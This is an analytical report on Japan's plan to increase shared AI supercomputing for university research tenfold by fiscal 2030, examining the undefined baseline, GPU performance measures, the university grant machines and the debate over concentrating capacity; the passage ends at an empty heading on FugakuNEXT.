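# Japan's plan for a tenfold increase in shared AI computing for research by 2030

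## What Japan's government decided

In March 2026 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national daily, reported that the Japanese government planned to increase the AI computing power of shared supercomputers at universities and national research institutes at least tenfold by 2030. The plan comes from the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), which is responsible for universities and much of Japan's public research. MEXT's *AI for Scienceの推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針* (2026), a basic policy adopted on 31 March, covers "AI for Science", the use of AI throughout research, from forming hypotheses and designing experiments to analysing results. The tenfold increase is part of one of the policy's 20 actions. In July the cabinet included it in the government's annual innovation strategy.

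### Supercomputers, GPUs and shared computing

A supercomputer consists of many processors, often thousands, on a network fast enough for them to work together on one problem. Scientists have used such machines for decades to simulate the weather, earthquakes or the behaviour of molecules. AI puts a different load on them. Training a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, mostly means multiplying big tables of numbers repeatedly. This work usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are much faster for AI than general-purpose processors. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which also takes many small calculations at once.

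Large GPU systems are expensive, and most research groups could not use one fully all year. Japan therefore shares them through the High Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI). Fourteen institutions take part, and researchers in any field, wherever they work, can apply for time on the machines. OECD's *High Performance Computing Infrastructure Project* (2025) describes HPCI as a fast network of universities and public research bodies with Fugaku at its core. Fugaku, the country's flagship supercomputer, is in Kobe and has been in service since 2021.

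The government wants to multiply shared capacity, meaning computing that people outside the owning institution can apply to use. This excludes companies' private data centres and GPU servers that laboratories buy for their own members.

### Action item 13

The 20 actions fall into four groups: seven on research, four on people, three on computing and six on research data. Item 13 is the second of the three computing actions. Item 12 covers help for researchers who need to rent or buy GPU time quickly from universities or companies. Item 14 concerns FugakuNEXT, the successor to Fugaku, which the ministry wants running by around 2030.

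Item 13 opens with the target. JST, the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which runs part of the ministry's AI funding, describes it in English as a rise of "tenfold or more" by fiscal 2030 in the computing that institutions share for AI for Science. The target covers only AI for Science, so the item does not commit the ministry to ten times as much computing for conventional simulation. But MEXT did not define which machines, or what share of a machine's time, count as "for AI for Science". It also gave no starting quantity or unit, which matters because each generation of GPUs is faster than the last, and ten times the speed takes far fewer than ten times as many chips. In its slides of 30 July, *今後の情報科学技術分野の取組方針について* (2026), MEXT gave a little more detail. It described the target as ten times "the present" level, counted FugakuNEXT towards the total, and said it was also considering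 computing obtained through private services and international cooperation.

The rest of the item is about access, so a tenfold increase in hardware would meet only part of the target if researchers still had to wait months to use it. The ministry commits to making HPCI quicker and easier to use, in stages, and to building a new system for allocating computing time, the "next-generation HPCI", by the same date as the tenfold increase. In the first stage, fiscal 2026, it aims to let researchers who win grants under certain AI for Science programmes pay for machine time out of their research money, and to drastically shorten the wait between applying and starting work. From fiscal 2027 it is to keep adding capacity, widen paid use and make the different machines work together better.

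Japan's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March, so the fiscal 2030 deadline falls on 31 March 2031. The policy covers the five fiscal years from 2026 to 2030, which the ministry calls an "intensive reform period". The ministry adopted the policy on 31 March 2026, the day before that period began.

The policy is a decision of one ministry, not a law. Item 13 includes no budget figure, although the ministry promises "bold investment" in general terms. MEXT also wrote that it would track progress with performance indicators and revise the strategy as circumstances changed, so it could raise or lower the target.

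About six weeks after adopting the policy, the ministry began surveying universities, technical colleges and national research institutes to find out who could supply the capacity. The survey, which ran from mid-May to 22 June and is described in MEXT's *AI for Scienceを支える共用計算資源に関する整備計画等のアンケート調査* (2026), asked what shared computing they held, what they planned to add, what worried them about sharing it and what stood in the way of building more. The ministry had already set the tenfold target before it surveyed the institutions whose plans would have to add up to it.

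The policy also sets targets for research output, training and infrastructure. By fiscal 2035, the ministry wants Japan to rank third in the world for AI-related papers among the most-cited 10% of all papers, and to rise from tenth to fifth in the share of its papers that are AI-related. It wants 3,000 example uses of AI in research within three years. Over five years, it wants at least 3,000 people trained to use AI in science at an advanced level, and about three automated laboratories open to researchers nationwide. By fiscal 2030, it wants at least 200 specialists in GPUs and similar computing, and five times the present capacity in the national research data store, NII RDC. It also wants to double the speed of SINET, the network that links universities and institutes, by fiscal 2028.

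### How the figure of ten took shape

On 6 October 2025, before the tenfold target appeared, ministry officials showed their Information Committee, an advisory body, a slide that described HPCI as already congested and called a strategic increase in computing an urgent task. They used the slide again on 14 January 2026 in MEXT's *AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針の方向性について* (2026), a paper on the direction the policy should take. The paper's draft timetable for 2026 to 2030 includes securing research computing in the AI era, alongside FugakuNEXT, but doesn't specify how much. The nearest thing to a concrete commitment was a first round of grants for new GPUs at HPCI members and similar institutions.

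Five weeks later, a one-page outline of the policy appeared in the Cabinet Office's *AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針について* (2026), slides dated 19 February. Under computing, it lists a "strategic" increase in shared AI capacity and better convenience for users, again with no multiple. The page uses the figure of ten for other goals: a laboratory system that could develop new materials ten times faster, and a cut in research and development time to one tenth in important fields. On 24 February the ministry presented a paper with an outline under the same heading, MEXT's *AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針について* (2026), to the subcommittee of its science council that deals with academic research.

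A committee of 15 experts, led by University of Tokyo engineering professor Yoshihiro Kawahara, reviewed the policy as it was drafted. Most members worked at universities or national institutes, and a few came from companies, including Sony and SoftBank. They met on 9 February, saw a rough draft on 10 March and a fuller one on 27 March, and the ministry adopted the policy on 31 March. The tenfold computing target is in the adopted text but not in the February outline, so it most likely first appeared in one of the two March drafts, in the same month as the Yomiuri's report.

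MEXT gave no calculation for the tenfold figure in the policy, neither a forecast of demand nor a total of the machines that institutions expected to build. The neighbouring goals, twice the network speed and five times the storage, are also round multiples. The figure therefore seems to be a statement of ambition, and whether it fits the need should be judged separately.

### The cabinet documents

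Between March and July 2026, the cabinet approved several documents that mention shared computing, and cabinet endorsement gives a ministry's policy more weight. MEXT collected the relevant passages in its slides of 30 July.

| Document | Cabinet approval | Shared computing in the passages MEXT quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan | 27 March 2026 | A strategic increase, centred on HPCI; no number |
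| Integrated Innovation Strategy 2026 | 14 July 2026 | An increase that aims at tenfold or more by fiscal 2030 |
| AI Basic Plan | 14 July 2026 | A strategic increase, as part of upgrading HPCI; no number |
| Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Support for AI for Science in general and for research facilities, FugakuNEXT included; no number |

Only the Integrated Innovation Strategy repeats the target, and its wording is softer. In March the ministry wrote that it would increase shared computing at least tenfold, while the cabinet's strategy "aims" for that increase. The strategy uses the same verb for its goals on data storage, network speed, automated laboratories and GPU specialists, nearly all of which the ministry had stated without qualification in March. The softer wording therefore seems to reflect the usual style of cabinet documents rather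 than a particular doubt about computing.

The strategy also assigns the computing target to two ministries, MEXT and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, a change that may matter more in practice. The industry ministry's own research institute, AIST, runs a large AI supercomputer that outside users can book, so the ministry's cooperation affects how much capacity there is to share.

The cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan the same day, less than seven months after the first. The plan covers AI across the whole economy. In its passage on research machines, the cabinet committed to developing Fugaku's successor and to expanding shared computing, but did not say by how much. The plan includes the tenfold figure only by reference, through an instruction to ministries to promote AI for Science in line with the March policy.

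### The ministry's reasons

The most immediate reason is congestion. MEXT wrote in the policy that HPCI was already short of capacity and urgently needed both more of it and a more efficient way of dividing it, though that passage gives no figure for the shortage. MEXT expected the pressure to grow as scientists begin to build foundation models for their own fields. These are large AI models trained on data such as protein or materials data and then adapted to many tasks.

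The plan reflects the ministry's concern about a relative decline in Japan's research strength, which it linked to a shrinking number of researchers, ageing facilities and rapid change in how research is done. Cabinet Office figures in the February slides ranked Japan around tenth in AI research, with about 1% of the world's GPU capacity, compared with 70% for the United States. The GPU figures include the data centres of private companies, which own most of the large systems, so they are a poor guide to how well Japan's university researchers are supplied.

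The ministry also believed that it had little time. MEXT's *AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針* (2026), a summary for a committee meeting in May, states under the heading "why now" that AI is changing the whole research process, that international competition is intensifying fast, and that the next five years will be decisive. In the policy itself, officials also cited population decline, reasoning that a country short of workers has more to gain than others from machines that take over or extend intellectual work.

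MEXT also argued for autonomy, calling it extremely important, for national security among other things, that Japan keep the ability to research and develop AI domestically without depending on other countries. It gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Japanese universities and institutes had spent years preparing data that contributed to such systems, the ministry wrote, yet parts of the resulting models and algorithms stayed closed. The English text of the July AI plan (Cabinet Office, 2026) made a similar but broader claim that how society uses AI agents is now "directly linked to national strength".

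More shared GPUs would give Japanese scientists machines in Japan, under rules that Japanese institutions set, but would not make the country independent in hardware. RIKEN, the national institute that runs Fugaku, is developing FugakuNEXT with the Japanese company Fujitsu and with Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the GPU market. The ministry also wants more research on advanced chips in Japan, but in the policy this is a separate, longer-term aim with no date or numerical target.

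## How much computing there is now, and what tenfold would mean

In the papers it gave its advisers between March and June 2026, MEXT did not say what amount of computing the tenfold increase would be measured from. The rough draft of 10 March already included the tenfold target, with a deadline of 2030 rather than fiscal 2030. Over the next three weeks, officials raised the target for people trained to use AI in science from 1,000 to 3,000 but left the computing target unchanged.

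In the adopted policy, MEXT set the goals for data storage and network speed as multiples of "the present" capacity, but left "the present" out of the computing goal until July. Present storage capacity is clear enough, because one institute runs the national data store and can look up its size. Shared computing capacity is harder to measure, because more than a dozen owners run different machines and open different fractions of them to outsiders.

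MEXT's *今後のHPCIの運営や利用制度等の方向性について* (2026), a set of June slides from the ministry's HPCI office on how HPCI should run in future, repeats the tenfold target without giving a baseline, and so does the version of 30 June. An unpublished baseline may exist. The working group on the next-generation HPCI meets in private, and the sum of the institutions' answers to the ministry's survey would be the obvious baseline.

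MEXT has also defined only loosely what will count toward the final total, leaving room for commercial and foreign computing. If rented commercial capacity counts in 2031, a fair comparison would also include what researchers rented in 2026, but nobody has published that figure.

### The ministry's count of GPUs

The closest thing to a baseline is MEXT's "provisional" count of 13,364 GPUs in 17 machines at the main Japanese research sites. Kiyoshi Kurihara, who heads the ministry's office for computational science, showed the list at an Osaka University symposium on 11 March 2026, beside similar lists for the United States and Europe. Its purpose was therefore international comparison, and the ministry has not adopted it as the starting point for the target.

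| Machine | Owner | Chip | GPUs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | Nvidia H200 | 6,128 | 46% |
| AI for Science supercomputer | RIKEN | Nvidia GB200 | 1,600 | 12% |
| Miyabi-G | JCAHPC, a joint centre of the universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba | Nvidia GH200 | 1,120 | 8% |
| Unnamed system | Japan Atomic Energy Agency | Nvidia V100 | 1,088 | 8% |
| TSUBAME4.0 | Institute of Science Tokyo | Nvidia H100 | 960 | 7% |
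| System linked to quantum computers | RIKEN | Nvidia GB200 | 540 | 4% |
| 11 smaller machines | Universities and institutes | Various | 1,928 | 14% |

Almost half the GPUs are in one machine, ABCI 3.0, which belongs to the industry ministry's institute. Without it the total falls to 7,236, so including or excluding it would change the baseline more than any other single choice. The baseline also depends on what "the present" means, because the two RIKEN systems were still due for installation by the end of March 2026 when Kurihara presented the list. They probably belong in the baseline if "the present" is the day MEXT adopted the policy, but they do not if it means the capacity researchers could use during fiscal 2025. RIKEN R-CCS, the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, describes the larger system as a platform for training language models, running AI agents and building fast AI substitutes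 for simulations.

The list also includes machines outside the shared pool. Kyoto University's 64 GPUs are on it, but on a map of HPCI from the same talk, MEXT noted that Kyoto opens only its machines without GPUs to outside users. The map also places the atomic energy agency, the space agency JAXA, the fusion institutes and RIKEN's AI for Science system outside the 14-institution core of HPCI. Some of these owners admit outside researchers under their own rules, but researchers can't apply for their machines in the same way. Excluding all of these, along with RIKEN's quantum-linked system, which is not on the map, leaves 9,664 GPUs, 63% of them in ABCI 3.0.

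Even in the core, owners share only part of each machine. In fiscal 2024 the nine main university computing centres supplied HPCI with about 55 of their 186 petaflops, or 30%. (A petaflops is a million billion arithmetic operations per second, and 1,000 of them make an exaflops.) The centres allocated the rest through their own schemes, some of which are also open to outsiders. A centre that raised its shared fraction from 30% to 60% would therefore double its contribution to HPCI without adding any GPUs.

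Fugaku is not on the list because it has no GPUs. Its general-purpose processors can do AI work, with a peak of about 2 exaflops at the precision common in AI training, but they are much less efficient at it than recent GPUs.

### What to count

A count of GPUs is easy to check and hard to inflate, but it treats a chip from 2017 as equal to one from 2024. Nvidia's V100, the chip in the atomic energy agency's machine, came out in 2017 and has a peak speed of 125 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflops) at 16-bit precision. Each GPU in a GB200 peaks at about 2,500 teraflops, 20 times as much.

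Peak speed accounts for this difference. It is the number of operations a chip could complete each second if its arithmetic units never waited for data. A peak figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Most simulations need 64 bits, or double precision, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much lower precision. Developers usually train them at 16 bits, increasingly at 8, and often run finished models at 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations per second on a chip designed for the shorter format.

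Sparsity can double the figure again. Since the A100 of 2020, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been able to skip half the multiplications when two of every four neighbouring values in a network are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Developers have to prune and retrain a network to create this pattern of zeros, and most training runs do not use the feature.

Together, these choices give one GPU in a GB200 several speeds, all of them correct:

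| Precision | Peak without sparsity | Peak with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.5 petaflops | 5 petaflops |
| 8 bits | 5 petaflops | 10 petaflops |
| 4 bits | 10 petaflops | 20 petaflops |

The highest is eight times the lowest. At double precision, the same GPU reaches about 0.04 petaflops, less than the older H200's 0.067, because Nvidia devoted more of the newer chip to AI arithmetic. A tenfold increase in AI performance could therefore bring a much smaller gain for scientists who run conventional simulations.

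Effective performance, the speed a machine reaches on a real program, is closer than peak performance to what researchers get, but it depends heavily on the program. Fugaku has a double-precision peak of 537 petaflops. It reached 442 petaflops on Linpack, a benchmark made up mostly of regular matrix arithmetic, but only 16 on HPCG, which moves data in the irregular way many engineering simulations do. Training a large language model typically uses 30% to 50% of a GPU's 16-bit peak. An effective figure is therefore meaningful only with a named program, and adding it to other machines' peak figures would mix two different quantities.

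Unlike these units, GPU-hours open to outside users reflect who may use the machine. One GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour, so 1,000 GPUs with 30% of their time open to outsiders supply about 2.6 million a year. All the GPUs on the ministry's list would supply 117 million a year if they ran without a break, but outsiders can book far less than that. This unit fits the target's wording best, since the ministry promised more *shared* computing, although it again treats old and new chips alike. The fairest measure would be GPU-hours open to outsiders, weighted by each chip's speed at one fixed precision. MEXT could collect the figures, because the institutions already know how much time they allocate and to whom.

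MEXT has used different units for different machines. It counted existing systems in GPUs, specified at least 50 exaflops of effective performance on AI work for FugakuNEXT, and used "AI performance" for new university machines. It did not state the numerical precision for either of the last two figures. Adding these figures up would not give a meaningful total.

### The 13,364 GPUs on one scale

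Multiplying each entry on the ministry's list by the manufacturer's 16-bit peak, without sparsity, puts the machines on one scale.

| Chip | Launched | Peak per GPU | GPUs on the list | Combined peak | Share of combined peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 0.125 petaflops | 1,216 | 0.2 exaflops | 1% |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.31 petaflops | 824 | 0.3 exaflops | 2% |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and GH200 | 2022–2024 | 0.99 petaflops | 8,592 | 8.5 exaflops | 56% |
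| AMD MI300A | 2023 | 0.98 petaflops | 376 | 0.4 exaflops | 2% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2.5 petaflops | 2,356 | 5.9 exaflops | 39% |

The total is about 15 exaflops. The V100s make up 9% of the GPUs but only 1% of the speed, so retiring them all would barely change the total. The two RIKEN systems have 16% of the GPUs but account for 35% of the speed, so whether the baseline includes them matters much more than their GPU count suggests. Without them, the total is just under 10 exaflops. The HPCI core alone provides about 9 exaflops.

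On this scale, a tenfold increase would mean between 90 and 150 exaflops, depending on which machines MEXT counts in its baseline. In GPUs, it would mean about 97,000 for the HPCI core or 134,000 for the whole list.

The choice of precision could matter even more than the choice of machines. If MEXT took today's 15 exaflops as its baseline but rated all new GPUs at 4 bits with sparsity, it would need about 6,800 more GB200 GPUs to reach the tenfold target. If it rated old and new machines on the same 16-bit scale, it would need about 55,000. Nothing suggests that MEXT plans to mix precisions, but the target doesn't rule it out because it doesn't state a precision.

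### A worked example

The ministry's figures already show the problem on a small scale. When MEXT planned grants for new machines at HPCI members, it assumed that a typical installation would have about 500 latest-generation GPUs and deliver 4 to 5 exaflops of "AI performance". Kyushu University, which won one of the grants, describes an addition of at least 144 GPUs. AIST advertises about 6 exaflops for ABCI 3.0, which has 12 times as many GPUs as the installation MEXT assumed. If these performance figures are taken at face value, two university machines of the assumed size would outperform ABCI 3.0, the largest AI supercomputer on the ministry's list.

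AIST's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. An H200 reaches about 0.99 petaflops on that basis, and 6,128 of them reach 6.1 exaflops.

The ministry's figure works out at 8 to 10 petaflops per GPU. No GPU on the market when the ministry drew up the plan came near that at 16 bits without sparsity. The figure fits Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, at 8 bits with sparsity, where the peak is 9 to 10 petaflops depending on the version. It would also fit 4 bits without sparsity, and the ministry did not say which it meant. The same chips reach 2.25 to 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits without sparsity.

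| Basis | 500 new GPUs | ABCI 3.0 | ABCI 3.0 compared with the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4–5 exaflops | About 6 exaflops | 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast |
| 16 bits, no sparsity | 1.1–1.25 exaflops | 6.1 exaflops | About 5 times as fast |
| 8 bits, with sparsity | 4.5–5 exaflops | 24 exaflops | About 5 times as fast |

On either common basis, ABCI 3.0 is about five times as fast as the new machine. It has twelve times as many GPUs, but each of the newer chips is nearly two and a half times as fast as an older one. The published figures overstate the new machine's size relative to ABCI 3.0 by a factor of about four. Someone who added up press releases to check progress towards the target would make this error in the ministry's favour with every new machine.

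### How fast the total has to grow

A tenfold increase over the five years from the end of March 2026 to the end of March 2031 works out to an average of 58% growth a year, or doubling every 18 months.

Chips alone have improved almost that fast. At 16 bits without sparsity, the A100 was 2.5 times as fast as the V100, the H100 was about 3.2 times as fast as the A100, and each GPU in a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Together, these gains made chips 20 times as fast between 2017 and 2024, an increase of about 53% a year. The headline figures rose by a factor of 160, from 125 teraflops at 16 bits for the V100 to 20,000 at 4 bits with sparsity for each GPU in a GB200, because shorter numbers and sparsity added a further factor of 8.

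Even so, institutions can't replace all their GPUs with the newest chip at once. The university grants, for example, require recipients to keep their new machines in shared use for at least five years, so chips bought in 2026 or 2027 will still be running at the deadline. If institutions replaced a fifth of the GPUs on the list each year, starting with GB200s, and chips kept improving by 53% a year, the same number of GPUs would be about six times as fast by March 2031 as today. A tenfold increase would then require around 22,000 GPUs, about 60% more than now. If chips improved by only 25% a year, it would require about 37,000.

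Those numbers are fairly close to what the ministry already expects, since MEXT put FugakuNEXT alone at roughly 14,000 GPUs or more. A tenfold rise in the number of GPUs, to more than 130,000, would go far beyond those expectations. If the ministry means peak AI performance, the target is demanding, but institutions could meet it mostly by continuing to buy at a somewhat higher rate than now. A target in GPU-hours would require a much larger build-out.

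Faster chips also use more electricity. A V100 draws up to 300 watts and each GPU in a GB200 up to 1,200, so performance per watt rose only about fivefold over the same seven years, or 26% a year. At that rate, performance per watt would roughly triple by 2031, so ten times the computing would need about three times the power.

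## New GPUs at university centres

The first new GPUs to count towards the target will come from a MEXT grant programme. The ministry received 7.6 billion yen for it in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget and opened applications on 5 February 2026, about a month before the tenfold figure appeared in a draft. The money covers GPUs at institutions that share their machines through HPCI, and rebuilding the online system where researchers apply for time on those machines.

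### The terms of the grants

At the budget stage, officials planned two or three grants of up to 5 billion yen each. Winners were to install their 500 or so GPUs in existing computing centres. By the time MEXT published the call, it had split the programme into two tracks. One offered about two grants of up to 4 billion yen each for large new systems, and its guideline size fell from about 500 GPUs to "several hundred". The other offered about three grants of up to 500 million yen each to institutions that already had GPUs and could share them more efficiently, for example with better cooling or a small test system. Five grants at the maximum would have cost 9.5 billion yen, so MEXT could not have paid every winner the full amount.

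Applicants had to show that they had, or would have, the high-voltage power supply, floor space, staff and operating funds for the new equipment. Winners of the large grants must open their machines to HPCI users by the end of March 2028, and those in the smaller track must have theirs running a year earlier. MEXT said that "part or all" of the capacity should go to HPCI but set no minimum share for outside users. It gave institutions four weeks to apply, which probably favoured centres that already had a plan and spare electrical capacity.

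MEXT received seven applications in each track and chose two from each: Tokyo and Kyushu for large systems, and Hokkaido and Tsukuba for smaller improvements. All four universities already supplied GPU time to HPCI, so the programme enlarges existing sites. Kyushu University's press release *「AI for Scienceに不可欠な計算資源の戦略的増強」事業の採択および4大学による覚書締結について* (2026) summarises the memorandum the four signed on 8 June 2026. They agreed to run joint research, train staff together, and share and standardise what they learn about installing and operating GPU systems.

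### The four machines

The universities presented their plans to MEXT's HPCI committee on 30 June 2026. None of them named the company that would supply its machine.

| University | Machine | New GPUs | Chip | Share for HPCI | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyushu | Genkai-D (provisional name) | 144 | Nvidia GB300 | About 70% | Early fiscal 2027 |
| Tokyo | New integrated system | 720 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | At least 80% | June 2027 |
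| Tsukuba | Extension of Sirius | 36 | AMD MI300A | All of it, for AI for Science | Fiscal 2026 |
| Hokkaido | Extension of Grand Chariot 2 | 32 | Not named | 28 GPUs | April 2027 |

Genkai-D consists of two racks of 72 GPUs, connected to Kyushu's current supercomputer, Genkai. In his slides for MEXT's committee, Kazuki Yoshizoe of the university's computing centre wrote that Kyushu designed it mainly for inference, which means running finished models. It will host open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and pass other requests to commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers can use a local model on confidential data and keep an old version to repeat an experiment, whereas a company may change or withdraw its model at any time.

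Kyushu also wants to run AI agents around the clock to read experiment logs and suggest the next experiment. In a survey of its researchers, nearly all respondents wanted such a service. Supercomputer centres normally run jobs in batches, with a queue and a fixed end time, so an always-on service needs different software and rules. Yoshizoe gave this as the reason for keeping 30% of Genkai-D for Kyushu's own use at first, and offered HPCI a larger share once the university had worked out how to run it.

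Tokyo's system is five times as large. According to its plan for MEXT, the grant is 3.63 billion yen, nearly half of the programme's funding, and the university will pay for storage and cooling work itself. It promised HPCI at least 4,976,640 GPU-hours, the output of 576 GPUs running for 360 days. A further 10% of the machine is for companies. Tokyo asked suppliers for information through the official gazette on 11 March, a week after applications closed, and aimed to complete a tender and take delivery by the end of March 2027.

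That schedule depends on Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows the GB200 and GB300. If Tokyo cannot get it in time, it plans to buy 960 GB200 GPUs instead. That would give it a third more GPUs than the Vera Rubin system, but only 38% of the speed at 4-bit precision. The GB200 system also could not keep data encrypted during processing, which Tokyo wants for sensitive research and industrial users.

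The two smaller projects serve narrower purposes. Tsukuba is adding nine nodes, or individual computers, to Sirius, a cluster that opened in March 2026 and uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Under Tsukuba's plan for MEXT, user fees cover electricity and maintenance. Hokkaido University's *「AI4S対応GPUテストベッド」の整備* (2026), a one-page plan, offers each research project one to four GPUs for its exclusive use, mainly for research that combines AI with experiments or field observations.

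Only Tokyo exceeds the original guideline of 500 GPUs. Kyushu has less than a third of that number, and falls short even of "several hundred" unless it buys more than the minimum in its plan. The four projects add 932 GPUs, about 7% of the 13,364 on the ministry's March list. Because most are new models, they would raise the list's combined peak 16-bit speed by a little over a fifth. Tokyo accounts for 77% of the new GPUs.

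The plans also appear to rate old and new GPUs on different terms. Tokyo expects its supply to HPCI to grow about 2.5 times in GPU-hours between fiscal 2025 and 2028, but 30.6 times in "AI performance". Its totals fit an 8-bit rating for the old GPUs and a 4-bit rating for the new ones. At 8 bits for both, the increase would be roughly 16 times. Hokkaido's slides, which MEXT (2026) published, give a combined 8-bit speed of 300 petaflops for the 32 new GPUs and 190 for the 96 existing ones. The figure for the new GPUs fits Nvidia's Blackwell chips with sparsity, while the figure for the existing ones fits the H100 without it. On equal terms, the new GPUs together would be about four-fifths as fast as the existing ones.

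### Few other institutions have plans

MEXT's survey of May and June suggests that most further growth will have to come from a small number of sites. In the provisional results, 536 of the 933 institutions surveyed had replied. Some sent answers from more than one department, making 544 responses in total. Only 44 of these came from places that already had shared computing.

| Plans for shared computing | Responses | Share |
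|---|---|---|
| Plan to replace, extend or build a system | 38 | 7% |
| Want to consider it, but have decided nothing | 44 | 8% |
| No intention to consider it, or don't know | 462 | 85% |

The survey included small private universities and technical colleges, so the low number of plans is unsurprising. The institutions that did not reply are probably even less likely to be planning a machine. But 38 is more than twice the membership of HPCI, and the 14 applications for four grants also suggest that money limits the larger centres more than willingness does.

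In its June slides on the future of HPCI, MEXT listed ways to add capacity, including joint purchases by several institutions and the use of commercial clouds and data centres. Joint purchases could lower prices and speed up delivery. The slides did not set out a second round of grants.

### Spreading or concentrating capacity

In a lecture in Osaka in March 2026, MEXT's Kiyoshi Kurihara described two objections to putting GPUs at university centres. Some argue that researchers could rent GPUs from commercial clouds such as Amazon's or Google's. Others would rather concentrate public money on a few large resources, such as those of AIST and RIKEN, or mdx, a research cloud that universities run jointly.

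Kurihara answered that university centres are valuable mainly because they support researchers, train students and engineers, and bring different fields and companies together. He argued that how Japan treats these centres determines how broad its research base is. He did not compare costs or show how busy the machines were, so he left much of both objections unanswered.

University machines are cheap to use. At the same symposium, Takeshi Nanri of Kyushu's computing centre presented the work of a Tohoku University group that studies how language models work internally. The group had given up its own servers about two years earlier to save money, and found Genkai much cheaper than commercial clouds. Each of its papers typically needs more than 100 node-days, where a node is one computer with four H100 GPUs.

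Prices elsewhere support the group's account. Hokkaido University's *2025年度 北海道大学情報基盤センター萌芽型共同研究 提供可能計算機資源* (2025), a price list for a joint research scheme, lists a four-GPU node at 224 yen an hour, or 56 yen per GPU. At that rate, 100 node-days cost about 540,000 yen. Commercial providers typically charged around 2 to 4 dollars an hour for an H100 in 2025, so the same work would have cost roughly 3 to 6 million yen, a large part of many laboratories' annual budgets.

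This comparison understates the cost of university GPUs, because user fees generally don't cover the purchase price. Tokyo's grant works out at about 100 yen per GPU-hour if all 720 GPUs run without a break until March 2033. Adding Hokkaido's fee as a rough estimate of running costs brings the total to around 160 yen, still well below the cloud price and for a much faster chip. If the GPUs were idle half the time, the total would be about 260 yen, excluding the storage and cooling that Tokyo pays for itself. Owning is therefore cheaper for steady work, but the advantage shrinks quickly if the machine is often idle. Renting is also faster, because Tokyo's users will get their first GPU-hours about 16 months after the call opened.

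Idle machines do not seem to be the main problem at present. The Institute of Science Tokyo stops taking most outside applications for its TSUBAME4.0 supercomputer once it has allocated 30% of the machine to outside users. In both fiscal 2024 and 2025, it reached that limit in early August, four months into the year. Demand for the outside share was therefore strong, but these dates don't show how busy the whole machine was.

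A single large machine has the advantage of evening out the rises and falls in demand at individual centres. With a dozen separate queues, GPUs can sit idle in one city while researchers wait in another. The planned next-generation HPCI is meant to largely avoid this by sending jobs to whichever centre has room, so the case for many sites depends partly on whether that system works.

The strongest argument for concentrating GPUs is that some jobs do not fit on a small machine. Kyushu University limits jobs on Genkai's main GPU section to four nodes, or 16 GPUs, and stops jobs of that size after 48 hours. Hokkaido's limit in 2025 was six nodes, or 24 GPUs.

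A rough calculation shows the difference this makes. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The table compares a small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, and a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion. It assumes training runs at 40% of each machine's peak 16-bit speed.

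| Machine | GPUs | Small model | Medium-sized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 2 days | 1 month |
| Tokyo's new system | 720 | 5 days | 2 months |
| Genkai-D | 144 | 6 weeks | 1.4 years |
| Sirius after its extension | 132 | 3.5 months | 4 years |
| Hokkaido's new GPUs, largest allocation | 4 | 4 years | 50 years |

These times assume that one project has the whole machine, or the largest allocation in Hokkaido's case. A shared centre would rarely allow that for months, so in practice only ABCI 3.0 and Tokyo could train the medium-sized model. If Tokyo's 720 GPUs had been divided among five universities, each would have had a machine about the size of Genkai-D or smaller, and none could have trained that model in a reasonable time.

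Much academic work is far smaller, however. The Tohoku group runs most of its experiments on a single node and has published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ACL. It needs many small runs rather than one big one, so ten machines with 100 GPUs each would serve it about as well as one with 1,000. The smaller centres are also well suited to adapting existing models to a particular field, which takes far less computing than training them from scratch.

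**Support and training.** Nanri's lecture also gave an example of the help Kurihara had in mind. A team of physicists who simulate chemical reactions from basic quantum theory reported that ordinary users find it hard to use processors with so many cores well. The team could run the simulations it wanted only after Nanri adapted its program to Genkai. A cloud company might sell similar help, but a physics group would have to pay for it. According to Kyushu University's annual report for 2025, Kyushu also provides computing under contract to four other universities in western Japan, so one centre can support a region.

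None of this requires the GPUs to be nearby. The Tohoku group is in Sendai, about 1,000 kilometres from the machine it uses in Fukuoka. The argument about support favours keeping skilled staff at many universities, but those staff could help researchers use a large machine elsewhere. Staff learn a lot from running a system, as Kyushu hopes to with its always-on models, but a test system of Hokkaido's size may be enough for that.

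Yoshizoe also argued that finding enough electricity for new machines will be easier at several sites than at one. A rack of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, draws about 40 kilowatts, a Blackwell rack draws about 130, and Nvidia has announced one for 2027 that draws about 600. But such racks also need liquid cooling and an 800-volt direct-current supply, which many university buildings lack. A small centre might have to rebuild its machine room for a single rack, so the trend towards higher-power racks could equally favour a few purpose-built sites.

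Having multiple sites also protects users from gaps in service. Toshihiro Hanawa of the University of Tokyo estimated the useful life of a supercomputer at about six years, after which maintenance costs rise steeply and parts become hard to replace. He proposed staggering the replacement of flagship machines so that one is always running while another is being installed. The same reasoning applies to GPU systems at universities, although two or three large sites would be enough.

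## FugakuNEXT and how far the announced machines go

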